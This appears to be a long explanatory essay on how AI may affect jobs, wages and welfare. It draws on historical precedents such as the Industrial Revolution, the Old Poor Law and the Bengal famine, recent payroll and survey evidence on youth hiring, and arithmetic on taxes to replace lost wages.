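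The agricultural and industrial revolutions offer little comfort about the short run. Farming fed more people, but early farmers in Europe were shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, and shorter than their genes would predict, which suggests poor food and more disease. The harm may have lasted for thousands of years. In early industrial cities, small children died at very high rates. So even if AI resembles these revolutions, the people alive during the change could do badly while their descendants do well. Vaccines and clean water, by contrast, helped almost at once, since they improved health directly and did not change who controlled production. AI resembles both kinds of technology, because it speeds up medical research and also takes over paid work. Two revolutions are too few to show how long the bad period lasts, and farming differs so much from AI that its ten-thousand-year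 history is little help in predicting the 2030s.

A darker comparison treats AI as something like a new species, more capable than ours. Most large animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, and the Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread through Europe. On this view, the history of machinery is a poor guide to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison and regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. The comparison would fit if AI systems pursued their own aims and competed with people for land and energy. But software without aims can still replace a clerk, so the replacement of working horses by engines is a closer precedent for AI's effect on wages than the disappearance of the Neanderthals.

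Tooze warns that people use analogies whose endings they know, which consoles them and hides how new their situation is. He is writing about fascism and the nuclear arms race, but his warning also applies to optimists who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. It applies to pessimists who cite Engels' pause too, since that episode has a known and fairly happy ending in which British pay rose after the 1840s.

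Schneider and Vipond look to history for examples of large upheavals, a more modest aim than estimating a probability. Such upheavals are rare, so there are hardly any to study in the past few decades, and the effects of recent inventions are incomplete and mixed up with those of foreign trade. Older cases also show how slowly old methods can disappear. Water still powered many American factories at the end of the nineteenth century, and sailing ships remained in use long after steamships appeared. Most importantly, the older cases are finished, so historians can already follow the whole working lives of telephone operators and Victorian bootmakers. Nobody can do that for someone who started a first job in 2023 until the 2060s.

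## Are AI's early effects on jobs and pay following an earlier pattern?

Early evidence from U.S. payroll records since 2023 shows that employers have hired fewer young people for the jobs AI can do and have mostly kept their existing staff. Researchers disagree about how much of this AI caused.

### How researchers measure exposure

No statistical office records who lost a job, or failed to get one, because of AI. Researchers instead score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do, then compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. The most widely used scores come from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. They took the US Labor Department's lists of what people in each occupation do, and had human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. In simplified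 form:

*exposure = share of tasks a language model could speed up alone + ½ × share it could speed up with extra software*

If a language model could speed up four of a bookkeeper's ten tasks on its own and another four with software built around it, the bookkeeper's exposure is 0.4 + ½ × 0.4, or 0.6.

The score doesn't distinguish a bookkeeper whom AI replaces from one whom it helps. A measure based on actual use comes closer to doing so. Anthropic sorts conversations with its model Claude by task and by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with the model, though this covers only one company's customers.

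### The American payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use both measures. They followed firms that run their payroll through the company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their headline figure compares the two:

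*1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19*

Occupations exposed to AI employ 19% fewer young people than they would if they had grown at the same rate as less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025. About half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not a count of jobs lost. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

Almost all of the change came through hiring. Young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022, much like everybody else. Employment fell most in occupations where Claude's users tend to hand tasks over to it. Where they mostly work with the model, employment held steady or rose, especially for experienced workers. This is the best evidence that AI is involved, since high interest rates, for example, would not be expected to produce that pattern.

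Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms instead of occupations, using the résumés of 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to build generative AI into its business. Junior employment at these firms then fell sharply relative to other firms, again through slower hiring, while senior employment hardly changed. But firms that recruit AI specialists early may already have been planning to reorganise.

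The 19% is not a reliable estimate for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey, it was 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points), but not in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed jobs grew much faster in the survey than in the ADP sample. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains some of the difference. Some young people may also have found office work with employers that the ADP sample leaves out.

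### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found a similar fall in hiring. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, a language model scored each French occupation's exposure to AI, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact that the work requires. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hiring of people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts fell 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. The fall in the exposed occupations came to about 75,000 fewer hires a year.

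Endings of permanent contracts also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer vacancies to fill, which may explain part of the fall in hiring. The study found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. This is some evidence against mass layoffs, but young recruits are too small a part of most workforces for a drop in their numbers to show up clearly in the total.

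*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (CityNews, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad effect of AI on hiring or job separations. Its researchers used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026. They scored jobs by exposure to AI and separated those in which AI is likely to help the worker from those in which it could be a substitute. In jobs with low exposure, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% in the six months before ChatGPT to 3.3% in the latest six months. In the jobs most open to substitution, it fell from 3.2% to 3%. Hiring therefore fell more in the jobs that AI should affect least, the opposite of the French result.

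Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's researchers, says American tariffs, a population surge and changes in immigration make AI's effect hard to isolate. A finding of no broad effect therefore doesn't rule out a modest one. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, though people already in those jobs were no more likely to lose or leave them. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. Both Canadian findings can be right, because the Bank looked at unemployed people's chances of finding work and used an earlier starting point, so part of its gap may have opened before ChatGPT existed.

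### What else could explain the fall in hiring

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation had reacted to earlier rate changes. The gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI was 17.9 points before the adjustment and 17.8 after it. Their measure mostly reflects goods industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office jobs. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall, which is stronger evidence against rates as the cause.

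Many firms also hired too many people during the pandemic and later corrected the mistake. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took employment below its old relative level. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations made little difference to the results. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. Mehdi thinks over-hiring may explain the fall, because the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021.

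The effect of remote work is harder to separate from that of AI. Firms may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet, and the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can do. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes this point about the French figures, though its title ("Remote workers are the first to be replaced by AI") goes further than hiring figures can support. In a 2026 paper based on online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that allowing for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. In the payroll data, a similar adjustment reduces the gap only from 17.9 points to 15.2. Even among jobs that people can't do from home, those exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist, did worse.

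The American result weakens most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for education. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points, and adjusting for interest rates, remote work and education together reduces it to 8, which could be due to chance. They suggest that AI may particularly affect graduate occupations because it is best at the kind of knowledge that schools teach. But a general slump in graduate hiring would produce the same pattern. OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) notes that young people's prospects began to worsen before ChatGPT, and concludes that current evidence does not show AI to be responsible. But Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports a Swedish study that attributes part of a similar decline to AI. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for some office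 jobs, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Pay, productivity and profits

Base pay in American occupations exposed to AI has kept pace with base pay elsewhere, for both younger and older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on bonuses, commissions or company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Employers also rarely cut salaries, so a fall in demand for workers would affect pay only after a delay.

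A sample of full-time employees leaves out freelancers, whom clients pay by the job, as merchants paid handloom weavers by the piece. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the freelance website Upwork in 2023 and found that, within months of ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations were getting about 2% fewer jobs and earning about 5% less. Those losses are small, but they came from a far weaker AI than today's.

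Between February and April, Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees. Two-thirds used generative AI, but only 31% of those users had seen any gain in productivity. Over the next three years, the firms expect larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. Firms that don't lower their prices attract few of the extra customers who could bring work back. This price forecast may be wrong, though, since competitors with the same software could force prices down.

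Output and jobs have diverged most visibly in computer programming. Insee (2026), France's statistics office, finds that the industry's employment began falling about two years ago in both France and the United States, while its output kept rising. Most of the decline in employment seems to have been among young people entering the industry.

### The closest precedent

These findings most closely resemble the decline of craft bootmaking in Victorian Britain, which came through fewer young recruits rather than dismissals. German factories that installed robots followed the same pattern. Salaried workers have not yet seen anything like the handloom weavers' collapse in pay, and the Upwork figures are at most a faint parallel. Nothing so far resembles what happened to hand spinners or to telephone operators over 25, whose work disappeared while they were still doing it. California may be an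 exception, since unemployment insurance claims there suggest more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

The match with bootmaking is weak, however. A sluggish job market can also produce slow hiring and few departures without any new technology. The bootmakers' decline took sixty years, during which their industry created almost as many new jobs as it lost, while the AI figures cover less than four years. Hand spinning showed hardly any harm a few years after the spinning jenny appeared. For most of the period since 2022, AI systems could not carry out long tasks alone, so the figures largely reflect the effects of weaker technology.

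Experienced workers may also be safer because they have knowledge from the job that AI lacks. If so, that advantage will last only until AI acquires the same knowledge. Firms that stop training beginners will also run short of experienced staff in ten or fifteen years, unless AI can replace those staff by then.

### Signs of a break with the past

The Economist proposed the warning signs in the first five rows below. The last three come from the precedents.

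| Sign | Reading | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person growing by more than 2.5% a year | Between 1 and 2% in the US in 2025 | No |
| Real wages weak while productivity rises | US output per hour up by more than 2% in 2025, real hourly pay by about 1% | Mildly |
| A jump in profits | US profits high since 2021 | Not since AI spread |
| Heavy job losses in many industries | Unemployment of 4.2% in the US (June 2026) and about 5% across rich countries (spring 2026) | No |
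| A recession that removes jobs for good | No US recession since 2020 | Untested |
| Experienced workers losing exposed jobs faster | Departures down in the US, about level with other jobs in Canada | Only hints, in California |
| Pay falling in exposed occupations | US base pay in line with other jobs | Not for employees |
| Young people shut out of exposed jobs and finding nothing else | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample down 2% since 2022, while every older group grew | Possibly |

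A single year of growth in American output per person above 2.5% would mean little, because output per person grew much faster than that in 1984 and 2021, when the economy was recovering from recessions. A real break from the trend would take several such years in a row. The gap between pay and productivity is also an ambiguous sign, because similar gaps opened in the early 2000s. Labour's share of American business output was about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, but it had been falling since around 2000. That decline would have to speed up before anyone could attribute it to AI.

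Canada's unemployment rate is higher than America's, but it fell by 0.3 points to 6.4% in November, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026). Even a rise would be hard to interpret while tariffs weigh on the economy.

The figures for young people are the most important to watch. When dial telephones replaced operators, young American women found enough other work to make up for the lost jobs. Among young workers in the ADP sample, however, growth in jobs less exposed to AI has not quite made up for the fall in more exposed ones.

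Almost all of the routine jobs that America has lost disappeared during recessions, according to The Economist. In the next one, firms that have learned to manage with fewer junior staff may cut experienced staff too. Because all kinds of employers cut jobs in a recession, the layoffs themselves would be weak evidence of AI's effect. Employment in exposed occupations two or three years into the recovery would be more informative.

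## Would a collapse in wages leave people deprived?

If wages collapsed as they do in some economic models, most people would lose their main income, but they would be deprived only if nothing replaced it. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks people could still live well on dividends, government benefits or charity. That is possible, but it depends on who owns the machines and what governments do. Earlier losses of work offer some evidence about how governments respond.

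### How people starve when there is food

The economist Amartya Sen explained in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) how people can starve in a country that has enough food. He argued that people eat only if they have a claim on food, which he called an entitlement. They may grow the food, buy it with what they earn or own, or receive it from the state. A famine can begin when a large group loses its claim, even if the harvest is close to normal.

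Sen's main example was Bengal in 1943, where two to three million people died. By his figures, the food supply was about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending and hoarding had pushed up prices. Between 1939 and 1943 the price of food grains roughly quadrupled, while farm wages rose by about 30%. If a labourer's family needed 2.5 kg of rice a day and his daily wage bought 4 kg in 1939, by 1943 it would have bought only about 1.3 kg.

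Some historians think Sen relied on bad crop statistics and that Bengal really was short of rice. Even so, most of those who died were farm labourers, fishermen and craftsmen, who had to buy their food. Peasants with enough land to feed themselves were much safer.

Sen applied the same reasoning to rich countries. He thought the unemployment in Britain and the United States when he was writing would have caused widespread hunger without social security, despite high average incomes. Machines that took over most work would increase total output, so there is more reason to expect enough goods than there was in Bengal. But Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, points out that computers and robots may become cheaper while housing, energy and food become more expensive relative to them, because land and raw materials are limited. A cash benefit that looks generous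 today might then be too small to cover rent.

### The Old Poor Law

English workers who lost their livelihoods to machines already had a legal claim to support. From 1601 every parish had to tax property to help its own poor, and local officials called overseers decided who received what. Parliament designed the system after the terrible harvests of the 1590s, long before spinning machines existed. The economic historian George Boyer gives these figures for its cost in England and Wales.

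| Year | Spending on relief, as a share of national income | Real spending per head of population (1803 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1748–50 | 1.0% | 46 |
| 1776 | 1.6% | 64 |
| 1803 | 2.2% | 100 |
| 1821 | 2.7% | 114 |
| 1831 | 2.0% | 108 |
| 1841 | 1.1% | 62 |
| 1881 | 0.7% | 69 |

Spending rose fastest while hand spinning was disappearing. Boyer names the loss of wool spinning as one reason why many families in the rural south were close to subsistence by 1795. Another was that farm labourers' real wages in fifteen southern grain counties had fallen by 19% since about 1770.

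Parishes also topped up the pay of people who had jobs. The best-known scheme began in May 1795, when magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire set a minimum family income that rose with the price of bread. When a large loaf weighing almost nine pounds cost 1 shilling, a man was to have 3 shillings a week for himself and 1s 6d for each other member of his family. For a couple with two children, that came to 7s 6d, rising to 9s 6d when the loaf cost 1s 4d. If the man then earned only 8 shillings, the parish paid the remaining 1s 6d.

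Such scales usually operated only in years when bread was expensive. More commonly, parishes in the south and east paid an allowance to labourers with four or more young children, or supported men who had no farm work in winter. In 1803 about a million people, 11% of the population, received some kind of relief. It cost an average of about £4 each for the year, or roughly 1s 7d a week, when a farm labourer earned around 10 shillings a week. Many recipients were children or received help for only part of the year, but clearly most families could not have lived on relief alone.

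Relief was most generous in the grain counties. Sussex spent 22s 7d per inhabitant in 1802–3 and relieved 23% of its people, while Lancashire spent 4s 5d and relieved 7%. Poverty was worse in the south, but Boyer also thinks large farmers were using the system to cut their own costs. They dominated the parish meetings that set relief, and they needed many men at harvest but few in January. They laid men off in winter and let the parish support them, so shopkeepers and small family farmers paid part of the bill. Some of the money therefore subsidized employers, but it still fed people who had lost their winter threshing work to machines.

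The handloom weavers of Lancashire got less out of the poor relief system. Their weekly pay fell by more than two-thirds between 1806 and 1830, yet the county spent 4s 5d per inhabitant on relief in 1831, the same as in 1802–3 and the lowest of the fifteen counties that Boyer lists. This was partly because Lancashire's factories were hiring, so fewer of its other inhabitants needed help. The county average could therefore stay low even if old weavers were going hungry.

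### How well relief worked

The best evidence that poor relief saved lives is that the link between harvests and deaths weakened when systematic relief arrived. In medieval England, deaths rose when living standards fell. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2013), in *Living standards and mortality since the middle ages*, find that this link had weakened considerably by 1650 in a large sample of parishes, although people were no better off. In London it lasted another century, despite higher wages. The link faded in both places when relief arrived, though at different dates, which makes coincidence less likely. Better grain markets and the end of plague may also have helped.

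*The Old Poor Law* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2009), an earlier paper by the same two economists, shows that poor relief increased in emergencies. In six parishes spread from the south of England to Staffordshire, spending rose sharply in the bad years of the late 1720s and again in 1740–41. Just before the French Revolution, England spent about eight times as much per person on poor relief as France did.

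Families differed greatly in how much they needed poor relief. *Beyond the male breadwinner* (Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf, 2022) reconstructs the living standards of English working families over their lives, counting what women and children could earn as well as men. After 1700, living standards kept rising for small families with both parents alive. Large families, and those that had lost a parent, relied on child labour and poor relief until about 1830, so for many of them the first protection against hunger was a child's wages. Widows did worst. *Stature and relative deprivation* (Horrell, Humphries and Voth, 1998) concludes that relief only partly made up for the low pay of women who headed households.

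In the Irish famine, which was caused by potato blight and not by machines, national wealth did little for people who had no effective claim on it. Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, then the richest state in the world, but it had no poor law until 1838, and the one it then got relied on workhouses. Blight destroyed the main food of the poor from 1845, the workhouses could not cope, and about a million people died. The government spent about £10 million on relief, half of what it had paid in the 1830s to compensate slave owners.

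### The cuts of 1834

Leading economists, including Ricardo and Thomas Malthus, thought the Old Poor Law made poverty worse by discouraging work and encouraging large families. Alarmed by the cost and by the Swing riots, Parliament passed a new law in 1834. It grouped parishes into unions with workhouses, where conditions were meant to be worse than those of the poorest labourer outside. Real relief spending per head fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841, although many places quietly went on paying people in their own homes.

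The cuts let researchers test whether relief had been as harmful as its critics believed. Landowners bore much of the tax that paid for relief, so if it had also damaged the rural economy, the value of farmland should have risen after the reform by more than the tax saving. Clark and Page (2019), in *Welfare reform, 1834*, compared farm rents in rural parishes before and after 1834 and found no sign of the social harm that economists had alleged. The rents before and after the reform come from different kinds of records, so the study could miss a small harm, but not the ruin that Malthus feared.

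The harm from cutting relief is easier to see. Melander and Miotto (2023), in *Welfare Cuts and Crime*, collected records of more than 250,000 criminal charges from 1828 to 1840 and compared counties that had spent heavily on relief, and so lost most, with counties that had spent little. They estimate that the reform increased non-violent property crime, such as theft and poaching, by 17%, or about 2,700 crimes a year. The effect was strongest in winter, when farm labourers had least work. Charges could also have risen because landowners became quicker to prosecute, but that would not easily explain the seasonal pattern.

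### Improvised help in later upheavals

Vickers and Ziebarth call the Old Poor Law a "passive" response to technological change, because it already existed for another purpose and grew when machines put people out of work. They think most help in later upheavals was either passive or improvised in a crisis. America's Social Security Act of 1935 created federal pensions and support for unemployed people, disabled people and children without fathers. Congress passed it because of the Great Depression, which machines had not caused.

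Disability insurance came to stand in for help with lost factory jobs, and the share of Americans receiving it rose from 2.2% in 1985 to 4.8% in 2014. A study cited by Vickers and Ziebarth found that job losses in a state led to over nine times as many extra applications in the mid-1990s as they had around 1980. Congress had also relaxed the rules between those periods, so job losses explain only part of the growth. The programme also doesn't cover healthy people who lose their jobs, such as typists.

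Before the Second World War, governments hardly ever taxed the winners from new technology to help the losers. In 1910 the American federal government raised only 2% of national income in taxes, mostly through tariffs and duties that fell heavily on the poor. Income taxes began as a way to pay for wars. No government on record, therefore, foresaw a wave of automation and set up protections in time, which is a reason to worry if AI moves quickly. Vickers and Ziebarth doubt that the United States is ready for another industrial revolution, though they add that no society ever has been.

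### What people could fall back on now

Rich countries today start from a much better position than Britain did under the Old Poor Law. They are far richer, and members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend on average about 21% of national income on pensions, health care, benefits and other social programmes, roughly eight times the Old Poor Law's share at its peak.

Governments can prevent a sudden loss of work from causing poverty, as the United States did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Unemployment there reached 14.8% in April 2020, the highest since the 1930s. Yet the Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure, which counts benefits and taxes, fell from about 12% of the population in 2019 to about 8% in 2021, because Congress sent out cheques, raised unemployment benefits and paid parents a larger tax credit. Governments can also withdraw such support within two years,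 and when these payments ended, the rate went back above 12% in 2022. Congress borrowed most of the money and expected people to return to work, but a government could not safely rely on either if the jobs had gone for good.

America's permanent arrangements offer less protection. Most states pay unemployment benefits for no more than 26 weeks, and usually fewer than a third of unemployed people receive them. About half of all Americans get their health insurance through an employer. These arrangements suit people between jobs better than people whose occupation has disappeared.

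Income from ownership could in principle replace wages, since the income that workers lost would go to the owners of machines, buildings and land. But most people own very little. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households hold about two-thirds of the country's wealth and nearly 90% of its shares, while the poorer half hold about 2.5% of the wealth and 1% of the shares. Worldwide, the richest tenth hold about three-quarters of the wealth and the poorer half hold 2%, according to the World Inequality Report.

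If all income went to owners in proportion to their wealth, the poorer half of Americans would receive about 2.5% of it, compared with roughly 13% today before taxes and benefits. Output would have to rise about fivefold for them to be as well off as they are now. Even then, millions of people with no savings would have no income.

Poor countries have much less social protection to build on. The International Labour Organization reported in 2024 that 3.8 billion people, almost half of humanity, had none. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten was covered. The profits from AI may also go abroad, as the profits from Lancashire's cloth went to Britain, and Vickers and Ziebarth find it hard to imagine large transfers of income between countries. They suggest that poor countries instead weaken patent and copyright protection so that they can use the new technology cheaply.

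Poor countries can still provide some protection. India gives free grain to about 800 million people, a direct claim on food of the kind Sen described. The grain would not stop a displaced clerk from losing her home, but it makes a famine like Bengal's much less likely.

### How large a tax would replace lost wages?

Take a country that produces 100 units of goods a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Machines then take over all the work, wages fall to zero and output rises fivefold to 500. Paying everyone their old wage requires a tax of:

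*lost wages ÷ new output = 60 ÷ 500 = 12%*

The government also loses the taxes that workers used to pay. Suppose it raised 30 units before, 20 from workers and 10 from owners. If it pays workers 60 units and taxes those payments as it taxed their wages, it still collects 20 from workers. It then needs 70 units from owners, the 60 it pays out plus the 10 they paid before, which is 14% of output. OECD governments already collect about a third of national income in tax, so the rate is not extreme. Korinek similarly writes that a "small sliver" of the extra output would be enough to compensate workers.

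| Output after machines do all the work | Tax needed to replace wages | Tax needed to replace wages and keep public services |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 70% |
| 120 | 50% | 58% |
| 200 | 30% | 35% |
| 500 | 12% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 7% |

The calculation depends almost entirely on growth. If machines replaced everyone but raised output by only a fifth, the tax would take more than half of the country's output, although owners would still keep 50 units after tax, compared with 30 before automation. Full automation with so little growth is unlikely, but something like it could happen for a few years if wages collapsed before output rose. Governments would then have to borrow against future growth. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse after about three years.

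Owners could also move their companies or computers to countries with lower taxes, and the 60 units would buy less if housing and food had become more expensive. The 14% tax would prevent deprivation, but workers would take home the same 40 units as before, while the owners' income after tax would rise from 30 units to 430.

Restrepo suggests sharing the gains more widely, either by paying a universal income out of taxes or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land or minerals, and distributing what it earns. A public fund that owned computers or shares would not need a new tax approved every year, but the government would have to acquire those assets first, preferably before they became very expensive.

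### Would anyone have to pay it?

Vickers and Ziebarth expect the politics of preventing deprivation to be fairly easy because goods would be so cheap, though they worry that concentrated wealth could corrupt democracy. Other writers think it would be much harder, because the rich and powerful needed ordinary people when those people won their existing protections.

A good deal of history supports the view that people are treated better when their work or military service is needed. In Bengal in 1943, the government arranged subsidised rice for workers in Calcutta's war industries while labourers in the villages starved. Farmers in Sussex supported idle men through the winter because they would need them in August. About two in five British men had no vote when the First World War began, and Parliament gave it to nearly all of them in 1918, after millions had served. America's top rate of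 income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared twenty countries over two centuries and found that wars fought by mass armies did more to raise taxes on the rich than the spread of the vote.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this reasoning to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did that work, a government could collect its revenue from a few AI companies and keep order with machines, and it would lose little by neglecting its citizens. This could happen without any AI system rebelling. Companies and governments that relied more on AI would outcompete the rest, and people who lost economic power would find it harder to defend their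 political power.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar idea "the intelligence curse" in a series of essays from 2025. They compare AI to oil. A ruler who depends on oil revenue has less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or ask for their consent than one who depends on taxing their work. Drago and Laine want AI that makes ordinary people more productive instead of replacing them, and they want stronger democratic institutions before the change comes.

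Displaced workers in a democracy could vote for benefits, whereas most of the handloom weavers had no vote. It took a threat of revolution to pass the Reform Act of 1832, but people who already have the vote can support benefits without rioting. If most people lived on transfers, they could also outvote everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes only matter if officials, soldiers and judges respect the result, and that machines might be easier to command than soldiers. Past cases can't settle this, because no democracy has yet had an electorate whose work was unnecessary.

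Pensioners and children are the best everyday evidence against predictions of deprivation. They mostly don't work, and rich countries support them generously. Even under the Old Poor Law, most recipients of weekly pensions in many parishes by the late 1600s were over sixty, and farmers didn't need their labour for the harvest. But nearly everyone has parents and expects to grow old, and working people pay for pensions partly to earn their own. In 1834 Parliament cut relief most for healthy adults, whom voters could think of as a different sort of person. A minority displaced by machines could be in the same position, but if machines displaced almost everybody, many more voters would have a direct interest in the benefits.

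Oil states provide a partial test because their governments can fund themselves without taxing workers, and the results vary widely. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made average income among the highest in Africa, but a 2006 survey found about three-quarters of the people living in poverty. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care, housing help and comfortable government jobs. Foreigners do most of the work but get few of these benefits, so the benefits depend more on citizenship than on labor. Gulf citizens can't vote their rulers out. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, however, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of extra spending. His subjects had little leverage as workers, but he still had reason to fear them. AI might reduce that fear by making surveillance and policing cheaper.

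Political scientists disagree about whether oil itself weakens democracy. Michael Ross finds that it has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who follow countries over a much longer period, find no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy with strong unions before it found oil in 1969. Its public fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Alaska set up its own fund in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor halved the payment to about $1,000. Legislators have usually paid less than the original formula would provide since then, but no one has abolished the dividend.
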